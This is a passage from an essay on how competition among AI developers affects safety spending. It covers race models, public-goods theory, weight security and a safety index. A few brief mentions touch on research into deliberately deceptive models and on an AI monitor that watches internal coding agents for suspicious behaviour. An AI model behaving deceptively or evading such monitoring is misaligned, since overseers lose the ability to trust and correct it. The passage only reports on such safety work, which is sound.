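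Companies don't publish their shares of computing power, but Anthropic has committed to spend about a fifth more than OpenAI. Much of the money will go to Google, Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX, so the leading developers depend on a few suppliers that compete with them.

### What keeps new companies out

A new company would have to match some of that spending. In its October prospectus, Anthropic reported at least $417 billion of computing commitments that it must pay no matter how its business performs. TechCentral.ie calculates that this equals nearly 13 years of Anthropic's revenue at its early 2026 rate.

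*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) describes other advantages for established companies. Users' corrections help a company improve its model, and a better model helps its engineers build the next one. Customers also find it inconvenient to replace an assistant that has learned their habits. These advantages may be modest, since some economists argue that extra user data soon stops helping.

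More than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter came from models less than six months old, which suggests that customers are not firmly locked in. Both Anthropic and any new company would have to keep releasing better models to compete, which makes a long delay for safety expensive.

Open-weight models lower the barriers to entry because a company can build a product on one without paying to train it. They also push down prices. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Claude Opus 5.5. The research firm Morningstar estimates that the price of processing a fixed amount of text at a given quality fell from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents in October 2026. OpenAI cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July, and Anthropic cut the price of Opus by 20% in September.

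Price cuts are good for customers, but if usage stops growing fast enough to make up for them, AI companies will have less to lose and so less reason to be careful, as happened with American banks. Anthropic also warns investors that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains" compared with less cautious rivals.

### How much of the loss each company counts

Suppose AI companies are worth $3 trillion in total, and a disaster at any one of them would destroy all of that value and do $5 trillion of harm to everyone else. When deciding how much to spend on safety, a single company would consider the industry's whole $3 trillion loss. Each of three equal companies would consider only its own $1 trillion loss, and each of six would consider $500 billion.

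The table applies the earlier one-company model, in which each billion dollars a company spends on safety halves its own risk.

| | One company | Three companies | Six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss each company counts | $3 trillion | $1 trillion | $0.5 trillion |
| Share of the industry's loss | 100% | 33% | 17% |
| Share of everyone's loss | 37.5% | 12.5% | 6.3% |
| Risk each company accepts | 0.05% | 0.14% | 0.29% |
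| Combined risk | 0.05% | 0.43% | 1.7% |

The combined risk rises with the square of the number of companies. Six companies each accept six times as much risk as one company would, so their combined risk is 36 times as high. This calculation overstates the difference if only the most advanced company could cause a disaster, or if all of them would have the same accident.

The effect of competition on safety also depends on who suffers from an accident. If a faulty product drives customers to a rival, the company responsible bears that loss in full, and having more rivals makes customers easier to lose. Trout therefore expects strong competition to encourage safety spending against many kinds of accident, though not catastrophes, since safety is often part of a product's quality.

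### When more companies make the race faster

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models companies that divide scarce resources between speed, which improves a company's chance of reaching AGI first, and safety, which lowers the chance of a disaster. In the model, splitting the same total resources among more companies shifts some resources from safety to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

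A simplified race with invented numbers shows why. The first company to build AGI safely gains $3 trillion and the others gain nothing, while a disaster costs every company $3 trillion. The chance of a disaster equals the share of resources the winner devotes to speed, so a winner that devotes 25% has a 25% chance of causing one. If the whole industry devoted everything to speed, AGI would take a year on average, and at 25% it would take four years. Companies discount future gains and losses by 10% a year.

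| | One company | Three companies | Six companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | 14.5% | 25% | 27.9% |
| Average wait for AGI | 6.9 years | 4 years | 3.6 years |
| Each company's expected payoff when AGI arrives | $2.1 trillion | $0 | −$0.5 trillion |
| Chance of disaster if every company's resources double | 11.6% | 25% | 28.5% |

A single company can wait because nobody else can take the prize. With six companies, each has a one-in-six chance of winning, and a company that waits might still suffer a disaster caused by a rival. Each company's share of the possible prize is worth about $0.36 trillion, but its expected loss from a disaster is about $0.84 trillion, so every company would be better off if none of them built AGI.

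Companies race anyway, because one that quits gives up its chance of winning but can still suffer from a rival's disaster. Wioletta Dziuda explains that they "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins" (Harris School of Public Policy, 2026). This situation resembles the "suicide region" that Tan describes.

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues define the critical market size as the number of companies at which the expected payoff reaches zero. In this example, it is three. If the prize were twice as large as the loss from a disaster, the critical size would be four, but the companies would also take more risk, and the chance of disaster with four companies would be 33%. Nobody knows the critical size for the real industry.

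The critical market size also determines whether extra resources help safety. More resources always bring AGI closer. For a single company, this makes waiting more attractive because the prize it expects will come sooner, so it can devote a larger share of its resources to safety. With six companies, AGI is a bad prospect on average, so bringing it closer makes leaving the outcome to rivals look worse. Each company therefore devotes more to speed in the hope of at least winning the prize.

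A higher valuation can give a company more resources, since it can raise more money by selling the same fraction of its shares. In this model, a rise in every company's valuation could reduce the risk in a concentrated market and increase it in a crowded one. But the rise could also reflect a larger prize, which changes the incentive to race.

### When more companies make each one less reckless

Polborn (2025) reached nearly the opposite result a year earlier in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*. In his model, the industry is least safe with two companies and becomes safer as more join.

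Each company chooses how tightly to restrict its technology, for example by limiting what an AI may do independently. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, but if any company loosens them past an unknown limit, everyone suffers a catastrophe. Polborn compares this risk with the wartime fear that an atomic bomb might ignite the atmosphere.

The loosest restrictions determine the danger, so a company that is stricter than its rivals gives up some of its chance of winning without making anyone safer. All the companies therefore end up at the same level, and the one that values winning most determines what it is. In Polborn's numerical example, the chance of a catastrophe with N companies is

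1 / (1 + N²/(N − 1) × (1 + π/N)/(απ))

π is the value of winning to the most eager company, relative to its loss from a catastrophe. α measures how much a company improves its chance of winning by loosening its restrictions. If two companies compete and one has restrictions that are 1% looser, its chance of winning is 50.7% when α is 3 and 57% when α is 30. The table assumes that the value of winning is only a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe.

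| Number of companies | Chance of catastrophe, α = 3 | Chance of catastrophe, α = 30 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.7% | 41.7% |
| 3 | 6.1% | 39.2% |
| 6 | 3.9% | 29.1% |

When α is 30, a company with one rival raises its chance of winning by seven percentage points if it is 1% looser on safety. With five rivals it gains fewer than five points, because it starts with a smaller chance of winning. But the risk is just as great, since each manager stands to lose their own life however many rivals there are. A company with no rivals has no contest to win, so it would stay within the limit it knows to be safe.

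The models differ mainly in what an extra competitor changes. In the race between speed and safety, an extra competitor reduces what a company can expect to gain from waiting, so the company gives up less by hurrying. Polborn's contest doesn't involve waiting, and an extra competitor reduces the benefit of taking a risk. Polborn also assumes that all companies face the same unknown limit, so adding companies doesn't create more separate chances of an accident.

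The first model seems closer to the race to develop AGI, where time and computing power are scarce. Polborn's model better describes companies with similar AI systems deciding how much freedom to give them. Adding a competitor could therefore make companies rush their research but release products more carefully. Neither paper tests its result on real companies.

### Releasing too early, or waiting for a rival to go first

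Choi and colleagues study two companies that can release a product now or test it first. Suppose each product has a 55% chance of being unsafe. In each of two periods, a safe product with no competitor earns $10 billion, while an unsafe one costs its developer $10 billion and must then be withdrawn. If both companies release, each gets half of the profit or loss. Releasing without testing loses $1 billion on average in the first period. A perfect test would prevent that loss, so the companies would earn more in total if they tested first.

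But suppose a company that releases first keeps 80% of the market when its rival arrives. If any flaw in one product is also in the other, there is a 45% chance that both are safe. The extra 30 percentage points of market share are then worth $1.35 billion on average, more than the expected loss, so each company releases an untested product whatever the other does.

If the risks are independent, both products are safe only about 20% of the time, and going first is worth about $0.6 billion. A company will then wait if it expects its rival to wait, but it will release if it expects its rival to release, because the two would share the first-period loss. Choi and colleagues call this a race driven by fear of missing out.

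Companies can also be too reluctant to go first. Suppose two companies' products have the same flaws, there is a 60% chance that they are unsafe, and tests miss a quarter of unsafe products. The company that goes first keeps only 60% of the market. It can expect to earn $0.4 billion, while a rival that waits to see what happens can expect $1.6 billion. If both wait and test, each can expect about $0.7 billion. Neither therefore goes first, even though together they would earn more if one did.

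That caution costs the companies money but may benefit everyone else. Choi and colleagues find that if the possible harm to society is large enough and both periods matter equally, neither company should release in the first period.

The model covers only two companies, so it doesn't show whether six would be safer than three. Its results depend on how far a company can trust its tests, how similar the products' flaws are and how much of the market goes to the first company to enter it. It also assumes that a company can withdraw an unsafe product without further harm, which is impossible once other people have downloaded an open-weight model.

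### Would investors who own several rivals want a slower race?

An investor with equal stakes in every AI company doesn't care which one wins. In the example where both products have the same flaws and tests are perfect, two separately owned companies would release immediately and expect to make $3.5 billion between them. An owner of both would make them wait and expect $4.5 billion.

Most actual stakes create a weaker incentive. Google owns all of DeepMind and 13.4% of Anthropic, so if DeepMind took $100 of value from Anthropic, Google would gain $100 and lose only about $13 on its Anthropic shares. Funds that invest in both OpenAI and Anthropic have more reason to prefer a slower race. But a fund that also owns companies that buy AI may want better models sooner.

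Economists disagree about whether rival companies compete differently when they share investors. *Anticompetitive Effects of Common Ownership* (2018), by José Azar, Martin Schmalz and Isabel Tecu, found that ticket prices on the average US airline route were 3% to 7% higher than they would have been if the airlines had had separate owners.

In *Common Ownership Does Not Have Anticompetitive Effects in the Airline Industry* (2022), Patrick Dennis, Kristopher Gerardi and Carola Schenone reanalysed the data and attributed the pattern to the airlines' market shares, which form part of the measure of common ownership, rather than to who owned the airlines. Matthew Backus, Christopher Conlon and Michael Sinkinson studied breakfast cereals and also found that companies' prices fitted ordinary competition better than cooperation on behalf of shared owners.

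Investors who own shares in rival companies wouldn't need to tell managers to compete less. Miguel Antón and colleagues found in *Common Ownership, Competition, and Top Management Incentives* (2023) that managers' pay depended less on their own company's performance where rivals shared more owners. A manager with less to gain from beating rivals might be more willing to delay a release.

Common ownership may have little effect on AI companies, even if it affects airlines, because outside shareholders have unusually little power over AI companies. Anthropic's founders control its general shareholder votes, Mark Zuckerberg controls Meta's, and Google's founders hold a majority of the votes at Alphabet. These people have much more at stake in one company than a diversified fund does. Common ownership therefore seems unlikely to slow the race much unless the funds gain more influence.

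### The case against concentration

A company without rivals could charge much more for AI. Higher profits would give it more to lose in a disaster and so more reason to be cautious, but customers would pay higher prices, and some people who could benefit from AI would be unable to afford it. Choi and colleagues calculate that a monopolist releases AI at the best time for society only if the share of the harm it pays for equals its share of the benefits. For example, if customers gain $4 for every dollar of its profit, it should pay for a fifth of the harm it causes, and if it pays less, it will release too early.

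A government that depends on one AI company would find it hard to punish it. With several suppliers, officials could suspend one and use another. Trout describes the fear that a company with a decisive lead in AGI could turn its economic dominance into political control. Careful engineering wouldn't prevent this, because the AI would be doing exactly what its owner wanted.

Competitors also make it harder to hide mistakes, because they can test each other's products and hire employees who leave over safety. Former OpenAI staff who were dissatisfied with its approach to safety founded Anthropic. This improved one protection against disaster by giving researchers and customers another choice, but it also gave OpenAI another strong competitor, which probably intensified the race.

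Finally, when many institutions depend on a few models, one fault can cause failures in many places. Choi and colleagues note that a flaw in a widely used model could harm banks, hospitals and government agencies all at once. Ordinary software has already caused failures like this. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and disrupted airlines and hospitals around the world.

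Having more companies protects against shared failures only if their systems are different. Two companies with separately designed models may be less likely to share flaws than six that adapt the same open-weight model. Rivals that rent computers from the same supplier can also fail at the same time.

### What this means for mergers and public projects

The models' results differ most for moderate mergers. Merging six companies into three reduces the chance of disaster from 27.9% to 25% in the example of speed and safety, but raises it from 29.1% to 39.2% in Polborn's example with α at 30. In both models, disaster is least likely with a single company, but market power, political influence and dependence on one system would also be greatest in that case.

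A merger's effect also depends on which company disappears. In Polborn's model, buying a cautious competitor wouldn't make the others more careful, because the most eager company determines everyone's level of risk. Buying the most eager one could help if its new owner didn't share its priorities. A merger between American companies would still leave Chinese and open-weight developers competing.

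Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and supporting those that remain. The limit should come first, because extra resources make the race more dangerous when there are too many companies. Governments therefore have reason to be wary of subsidising every developer to improve safety.

A cautious government project could reduce the risk without a merger. If it had a good chance of reaching AGI first, the outcome would be safer, and the Harris School of Public Policy reports that private companies could become more cautious too. They would have less reason to fear that waiting would lead to disaster. The effect would be weaker in Polborn's model, where a careful entrant can't offset the danger from the most reckless company.

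A public AGI project would have to be large enough to compete without racing recklessly itself. That could be difficult if the government also wanted AGI for military power. The project would also need scarce chips and researchers, and taking them from the most careful private company could make the race more dangerous.

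## Which safety and security work do companies pay for without being made to?

How much each company spends on safety depends on the kind of work as well as the number of competitors. A company has more reason to pay for work that keeps its customers from leaving than for a discovery that makes its rivals' models safer too.

### Who gains from each kind of work

*Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, by Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, explains that markets may provide too little AI safety because it is a public good. That description fits some safety work but hardly fits the rest. The table sorts the main kinds by who benefits and includes a prediction of how well companies will fund each.

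| Work | Who gains most | How the company benefits | Likely funding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Making models reliable | Paying customers | Higher prices and fewer cancellations | Good |
| Protecting model weights | The owner, and anyone a thief could harm | It keeps its lead over rivals | Good against ordinary criminals, weaker against states |
| Safeguards against misuse | Possible victims | Fewer lawsuits, bans and scandals | Partial |
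| Published alignment research | Everyone, including rivals | Better models, and researchers who want to work there | Poor, unless it also improves products |
| Shared tests | Other developers, buyers and governments | Some credibility | Poor |
| Incident reports | Other developers and the public | Very little, and a report may lead to lawsuits | Worst |

Safeguards against misuse are in the middle because most of the victims aren't customers. A company that stops a criminal from using its model to rob a bank earns nothing from the bank, and strict safeguards annoy honest users by refusing harmless requests. Governments can give the company a stronger reason to add safeguards, because losing foreign customers to a ban is expensive even if the ban is short. In June 2026 the US government stopped Anthropic from releasing its Mythos model to foreigners on national security grounds and lifted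 the ban about two weeks later, according to NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns*.

Some alignment research is profitable. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer, began partly as safety research. It also made chatbots much more useful, so every large developer now pays for it. But a company may want to keep research secret if it improves its products. Blomquist and her co-authors see the same problem between countries, which may withhold safety tools to protect a technological advantage.

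In *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024), Oscar Delaney, Oliver Guest and Zoe Williams looked for gaps in companies' safety research. They found 80 relevant papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had published between January 2022 and July 2024. Three subjects had few papers or none: safety when many AI systems interact, designs that are safe from the start, and models deliberately made deceptive or harmful for study. The researchers didn't expect companies to gain much more reason to work on these subjects. Anthropic has since published several studies of deliberately flawed models, so the prediction was too pessimistic about at least the last subject.

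A company that shares a test or reports an accident also gives up some control over its reputation. OpenAI and Google DeepMind have the final say over how their own publications describe outside testers' findings, according to their answers in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine developers. Google DeepMind also said that it "aims" to tell governments if a model poses an unresolved serious risk to the public, which is weaker than a promise. California now requires large developers to report some serious incidents, so part of this work is no longer voluntary.

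### When one company is large enough to pay alone

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why groups often fail to pay for things that all their members want. Each member pays the full cost of its contribution but receives only part of the benefit. An exception is what Olson called a "privileged" group, in which one member would gain more than the whole thing costs. That member may pay for all of it even if the others contribute nothing.

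Suppose a $2 billion research programme would cut by 0.1 percentage points the risk of a disaster that destroys every AI company. That reduction is worth $1.75 billion to a company valued at $1.75 trillion, which is less than the programme costs, so the company won't pay for it alone. Three such companies would together gain $5.25 billion, far more than the cost, even without counting the harm to other people.

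If the programme reduced the risk by 0.2 points, it would be worth $3.5 billion to each company. One company could then pay the whole $2 billion and still gain $1.5 billion, while the other two would each gain $3.5 billion without paying anything.

A company will pay for the 0.1-point programme alone only if its own value exceeds $2 trillion. Anthropic's fully diluted value was $1.75 trillion on its first day of trading and about $2.27 trillion 15 days later. That rise was enough to make the programme worth buying, even if the danger had not changed. A fall in the share price could make it a bad purchase again.

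Three equal companies may still fail to buy the 0.2-point programme, because each would rather wait for another to pay. The sociologist Andreas Diekmann called this the volunteer's dilemma in 1985. If the companies decide separately and each is indifferent between paying and relying on the others, each pays with a probability of about 24%, and the chance that nobody pays is 43%. With six companies, that chance rises to 51%.

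Companies with unequal valuations can avoid this standoff. A programme that reduced the risk by 0.15 points would be worth $2.6 billion to Anthropic at its first-day valuation but only $1.9 billion to OpenAI at $1.25 trillion. OpenAI would never pay for it alone, so Anthropic would have no reason to wait. Olson thought the largest member of a group often pays a disproportionate share, and he and Richard Zeckhauser used this idea in 1966 to explain why the United States spent so much more on defence than its smaller NATO allies.

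Nobody can measure a change of 0.1 percentage points in the risk of a disaster, so a manager in this example could justify funding the programme by assuming 0.2 or rejecting it by assuming 0.1. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that rivals will use the results to release their own models sooner, in which case the company would have paid to help its competitors.

### What happens when everyone can give a little

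Companies can contribute any amount to most research, rather than having to make a single $2 billion purchase. Theodore Bergstrom, Lawrence Blume and Hal Varian analysed this case in *On the Private Provision of Public Goods* (1986). In their model, each person decides how much to give based on what the others give. Contributions add up, so when one person gives more, the others want to give a little less.

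Suppose a company with $10 billion to spend would put 10% of it into shared safety research if nobody else contributed. When rivals do contribute, the company in effect adds their contributions to its own budget and wants 10% of that larger total to go to the research. It then pays only the part its rivals haven't covered.

| Companies and budgets | Who pays | Total for shared research |
|---|---|---|
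| One with $10 billion | The company pays $1 billion | $1 billion |
| Three with $10 billion each | Each pays $0.36 billion | $1.07 billion |
| Three with $16 billion, $10 billion and $4 billion | Only the largest pays | $1.6 billion |
| Three with $10 billion each, deciding together | Each pays $1 billion | $3 billion |

Three companies with three times as much money between them fund barely more research than one company alone. They fund more in total when one is much richer than the others, because the rich company can't rely on the others to fund the research, but the total is still only about half of what the three would choose together. If every budget were ten times larger, these totals would be too, so rising valuations would pay for more research without closing the gap between what companies fund separately and what they would choose together.

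Moving money between companies that already contribute doesn't change total spending on the research. If one of the three equal companies lost $200 million to another, it would give $200 million less and the other would give $200 million more. The total also stays the same if the government taxes the contributors and spends the money on the same research. In this example, even a $1 billion grant paid for by other taxpayers would raise the total by only $36 million, because the companies would cut their own contributions by almost as much as the grant.

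Studies of charities usually find that donors cut back much less than the theory predicts, and the economist James Andreoni suggested that people also enjoy the act of giving. A company benefits from having its own name on a paper, which may help it attract researchers who care about safety, impress a regulator or win a cautious customer. The theory therefore predicts anonymous contributions better than it predicts research that a company can advertise.

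It also assumes that only the total matters. That is reasonable for research, since a discovery is useful whoever paid for it. But Jack Hirshleifer pointed out in *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot* (1983) that some public goods depend on the smallest contribution. A sea wall, for example, protects only as well as its lowest part. Safeguards against misuse are partly like this. If five companies refuse to help a criminal write malicious software and a sixth has an equally capable model that will do it, the five refusals do little to protect the victim. A company's safeguards are therefore hardly worth paying for unless the other companies have them too.

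### When business customers pay for safety

Companies do some safety work because customers will pay for it. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that provides an AI model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. The chatbot saves the agencies money, but an agency's reputation suffers if the chatbot gives bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

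The provider chooses how much to spend on safety training, then negotiates a fee with each agency. The agencies then decide whether to do more safety training with their own data, and finally they compete for travellers. An agency's own data is more useful to it than the provider's because it fits the agency's work. With one plausible setting of the model, 10,000 of the provider's training examples help an agency as much as 100 of its own, but the provider's examples help every agency at once.

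The provider may spend too little because it must pay for the training before it negotiates the fee. Safer training makes the chatbot more valuable, but the agency keeps part of the extra value by bargaining. In the setting above, if the two sides have equal bargaining power and the agencies pay by subscription and still do some training of their own, the provider buys only about a quarter of the training that would maximise the industry's combined profit. The agencies would all be willing to pay the provider to do more, but no single negotiation can arrange that because each agency bargains only over its own fee.

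The agencies have the opposite problem, because an agency with a safer chatbot has lower costs and can take travellers from its rivals. Those travellers are a gain for the agency but not for the industry. By Tsoy's formulas, two agencies with fairly similar services could aim for about 15% more safety than would maximise their industry's profit, and ten could aim for twice as much.

Travellers don't necessarily get too much safety as a result, because industry profit leaves out what they gain from better service and what they lose in an accident. Competition also reduces each agency's profits, which gives it less reason to invest. More competitors can therefore mean less safety overall, even though each agency does more than would be best for the industry's total profit.

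Tsoy assumes that only the agencies pay for accidents, though he finds similar results if the provider is liable too. His model has only one provider and leaves out catastrophes, so it is better at explaining why companies pay for reliability than whether they will prevent a disaster. In the model, a provider with more customers invests more, because the same training makes all of them willing to pay a higher fee. Anthropic has thousands of large customers, but none of them would pay much extra to protect strangers.

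### Which customers ask for safety

Customers differ in how much safety they want. *Who Will Make Money on AI?*, a paper by Gertz and Kilcrease (2026) for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, compares four sources of demand: businesses, consumers, governments and the AI companies' own use of their models.

Businesses tend to be cautious about AI. A power company that lets an AI system run part of its network could be sued if the system fails, and its security staff will watch what the system does. Gertz and Kilcrease think competition for such customers could cause a "race to the top", in which developers try to prove that their models are the most reliable. Anthropic gets most of its revenue from businesses, while OpenAI relies more on consumers, so Anthropic should face more of this pressure.

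But buyers can reward safety only if they can recognise it. Developers publish model cards, which describe a model's abilities and test results, but they write them mainly for technical readers and don't use a common format. A hospital choosing between two models would struggle to tell from the cards which is less likely to cause harm there. The economist George Akerlof described the result in *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). If buyers can't tell good products from bad ones, they won't pay extra for the good ones, and sellers have less reason to make them.

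Consumers ask for less of this work. A user may worry that a chatbot will leak her messages, but she has little reason to care whether the same model helps criminals attack other people's computers. Most people don't read the terms of the services they use. A company that depends on subscriptions or advertising also needs people to spend a lot of time with its product, which doesn't always make the product safer.

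Governments are the customers most likely to care about catastrophes, since they have to deal with the consequences, and they can write safety requirements into contracts. But an army or a police force may ask a developer to remove safeguards, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic.

Gertz and Kilcrease are most worried about models that a company keeps for itself. No customers can complain about these models or outsiders test them, and the company may install weaker safeguards because it doesn't expect the public to use a model that someone could later steal or leak. However, keeping a model private reduces the number of people who can misuse it. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outsiders tested its latest model only after it was in broad use inside the company, but also said that it uses another model to monitor its internal coding agents and report suspicious behaviour.

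This demand will matter more if companies use their best models mainly to build better ones, as Anthropic hopes to. Gertz and Kilcrease based their paper on confidential interviews and published sources, and don't estimate how much customers would pay for safety. Their ranking of the four markets is plausible, but nobody has tested it against what companies spend.

### What can outsiders measure?

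The simplest test of these predictions would be to compare safety budgets, but none of the leading companies publishes a usable one. Even if they did, the budgets would be hard to compare, because one company might count the cost of making a chatbot polite as safety work while another might count only research on catastrophes.

Individual grants are easier to find. In February 2026, OpenAI promised $7.5 million to the Alignment Project, a fund the UK's AI Security Institute set up for independent research. At the rate it was earning revenue in the autumn, OpenAI takes in that much in about 80 minutes. The comparison fits the prediction that companies give little to research everyone can use, but it leaves out what OpenAI spends on its own researchers, which is surely far more.

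Figures for safety staff are nearly as scarce. The Future of Life Institute asked companies how many technical employees work mainly on AI safety research. Only Z.ai, the Chinese company also known as Zhipu AI, gave a number, "10+". That team works on immediate product safety, such as blocking harmful requests. OpenAI listed eight subteams and projects without saying how many people work on them. A head count would also leave out engineers who do safety work as part of another job, and it would count a new graduate the same as a leading researcher.

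Computing power might be a better measure, because companies have less of it than they want and have to choose what to use it for. In July 2023 OpenAI promised that over the next four years it would use a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then for research on controlling superintelligence. Less than a year later, it disbanded the team responsible. The promise would have been a poor measure anyway, since a fifth of what OpenAI had in 2023 is a tiny share of what it uses now. It can also be hard to decide which computing counts as safety work, because training a model to follow instructions makes it both safer and easier to sell.

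Publications are the easiest work to count, and they are the right measure of how much companies contribute to public knowledge. They are a weaker measure of total effort, because a company may keep a method secret if criminals or rivals could use the details. Companies also publish policies. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) found that 12 companies published or updated a frontier safety framework in 2025. These documents explain how a company plans to manage the risks of more capable models, but writing one costs very little compared with carrying it out.

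### The AI Safety Index

The Future of Life Institute's index combines many of these signals. Seven outside experts graded the companies in six areas, using evidence up to 3 June 2026 on 37 indicators, and the institute averaged their grades on a scale where 4 is an A.

| Company | Overall grade | Score | Existential safety | Information sharing | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | D+ | B+ | Yes |
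| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | D+ | B- | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | D | B- | Yes |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | F | D+ | Yes |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D | No |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | F | D | No |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | D- | No |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | D- | No |

Every company scored lower for existential safety than for information sharing. This only loosely fits the idea that companies neglect work that mostly benefits others, because sharing information also benefits others. Information sharing probably scores higher because publishing a document is cheap. The existential safety grade covers plans for controlling systems that don't exist yet, and nobody knows how to write those plans well.

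The grades are a poor measure of spending. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that the grades depend largely on public policies, research and what companies disclose. A company that does careful work in private would look worse than one that describes ordinary work in detail. The five companies that answered the survey took the top five places. There is no way to tell how much of this is because careful companies are more willing to answer and how much is because answering improves the grade. Taking part is one of the 37 indicators.

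The institute also campaigns for limits on AI. Another indicator is whether a company endorsed a statement, organised by the institute, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. Reviewers could give this little weight, since each chose how much every indicator counted. NDTV reported that Mistral, the French company in last place, told AFP the index doesn't suit its approach of releasing models that anyone can download and modify. That is a fair complaint about some indicators, but it doesn't explain why Mistral had published no safety framework.

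The index does not clearly support the idea that a higher valuation leads to more safety work. The reviewers gave xAI an F, although its owner, SpaceX, listed that month at more than twice Anthropic's valuation. SpaceX's value comes partly from rockets, so this is a weak test. Nine companies are too few for a better test, especially when they also differ in their founders, their customers and the laws they face.

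### Why a company may guard its own weights too weakly

An AI company worth a trillion dollars can afford to protect its model weights well, because protecting them mostly costs money. The weights are among the most valuable things it owns, but it would lose less from their theft than that suggests.

A company whose model is stolen can keep selling it, because the thief has only taken a copy. Customers also move on to newer models within months, so a thief who needed half a year to build a product from stolen weights would win few of them. A foreign intelligence service might never sell the model and instead use it to attack computer networks. Those attacks would be terrible for the victims but would cost the developer very little revenue. Theft hurts the owner most when it lets a close rival catch up, or when the thief also learns how the company trained the model.

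Even a company that counts its own losses correctly will spend less on preventing them than it expects to lose. Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb showed in *The Economics of Information Security Investment* (2002) that, for two broad kinds of security spending, a company should spend at most about 37% of its expected loss. A company facing a 10% chance of a theft that would cost it $20 billion has an expected loss of $2 billion, so it should spend at most about $740 million. Tsoy notes that his formula for safety accidents has the same form as one of theirs, though he uses it for a different purpose. In both formulas, each extra dollar buys less protection than the one before.

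Strong security also slows researchers down, because they need permission and a locked room to work with a model instead of being able to copy it to any computer they like. In a race, that delay could hurt a company more than the expense of guards and locks.

Companies cannot stop some attackers by themselves. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Sella Nevo and colleagues at the research organisation RAND, defines five levels of security. The lowest should stop amateurs, and the highest should stop the most capable states even when they make stealing a model's weights a top priority. Nevo and his colleagues thought that no company could reach the highest level at the time, and that doing so would probably require help from governments. When Anthropic introduced stricter protections in May 2025, it said they were not meant to stop the most sophisticated state attackers. Outsiders cannot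 easily check whether a company has reached a given level. The Future of Life Institute leaves spending on weight security out of its index because companies rarely disclose it, often for the good reason that details would help thieves.

A model's owner doesn't control all of its protection either. Anthropic runs its models on computers that belong to Amazon, Google and others, so a weakness at one supplier could expose weights that Anthropic guards well in its own offices. If several companies have similar models, a state that wants one will probably attack the company that is easiest to steal from, so a company that spends heavily on security may only divert the attack to a competitor.

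## Can competing companies agree to slow down or share safety work?

A company that slows down alone may lose its place to a rival without making anyone much safer. An agreement could solve this problem, and two leaders in the race to AGI have said they would like it to go more slowly. At Davos in January 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said a slightly slower pace might be good "so that we can get this right societally", and Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed. On another panel, Hassabis answered "I think so" when asked whether he would support a pause if every company and country joined in, according to Transformer's *AI CEOs want to slow down. The world’s too busy to help*.

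Amodei saw China as the main obstacle to an agreement to slow down. According to a World Economic Forum transcript, he said it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" with geopolitical adversaries. If the United States stopped selling chips to those adversaries, he said, the race would be between him and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis, and he was "very confident" that the two of them could work it out. Economic theory suggests that even two willing companies could find this difficult.

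### A race that both companies want to stop

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, model two companies that keep improving their AI until each decides to stop. A company that stops can't start again, but it still earns money from the AI it has built. Its earnings are higher the better its AI is, and lower the better its rival's is. Until both companies stop, a disaster could destroy them both, and the risk depends on how advanced the leading AI is.

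Suppose another month of development would raise all of a company's future profits by 3% if its rival paused development, but carry a 2% risk of disaster. The company should continue. If the risk later reaches 4% a month, it should stop, provided that its rival stops too.

If each company sees the other's decisions instantly, the race never goes beyond the point where the gain equals the risk. A company can stop there knowing that its rival will notice and stop too, because with nobody left to race, the rival would lose more than it gained by going further. The race still goes at least as far as a single company with no rivals would take it.

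As in the simpler race models, multiplying every profit by ten doesn't change the level of risk at which companies stop, but stronger rivalry raises it. In one of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, if the unit of time is a year, companies that always split the market equally stop when the risk reaches about 26% a year. If a one-year lead would raise a company's market share from 50% to 73%, they may continue until the risk reaches about 55% a year.

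### Why each company waits for the other

When one company stops training a model, its rival doesn't find out immediately. Until the rival finds out and stops too, the first company falls behind and the danger continues, so each company would prefer to stop second. If companies find out quickly enough, both eventually stop, but only after overshooting the limit. The shorter the average delay, the less they overshoot. If they find out too slowly, both may race until there is a disaster.

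The table uses another of Fudenberg and Koh's examples, in which racing carries a 63% chance of disaster each year. It shows what each choice is worth to a company, in years of its current profit.

| | News takes 1 month on average | 6 months | 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both stop now | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| The rival has stopped, and the company continues until it finds out | 9.6 | 8.1 | 5.5 |
| The company stops, and the rival continues until it finds out | 9.1 | 6.3 | 3.2 |
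| Both race forever | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| The company stops, and the rival never does | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 |

With these numbers, stopping first is worse than racing forever only if the rival takes more than 15 years on average to learn that the first company has stopped. Even at the lowest risk at which both companies would want to stop, about 39% a year, the delay would have to exceed five years. AI companies would surely learn of a rival's decision sooner than that, so delay alone doesn't explain why they keep racing.

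### When a rival might never stop

Suspicion can do more damage. If a company thinks its rival may never stop, stopping first could mean falling behind for nothing.

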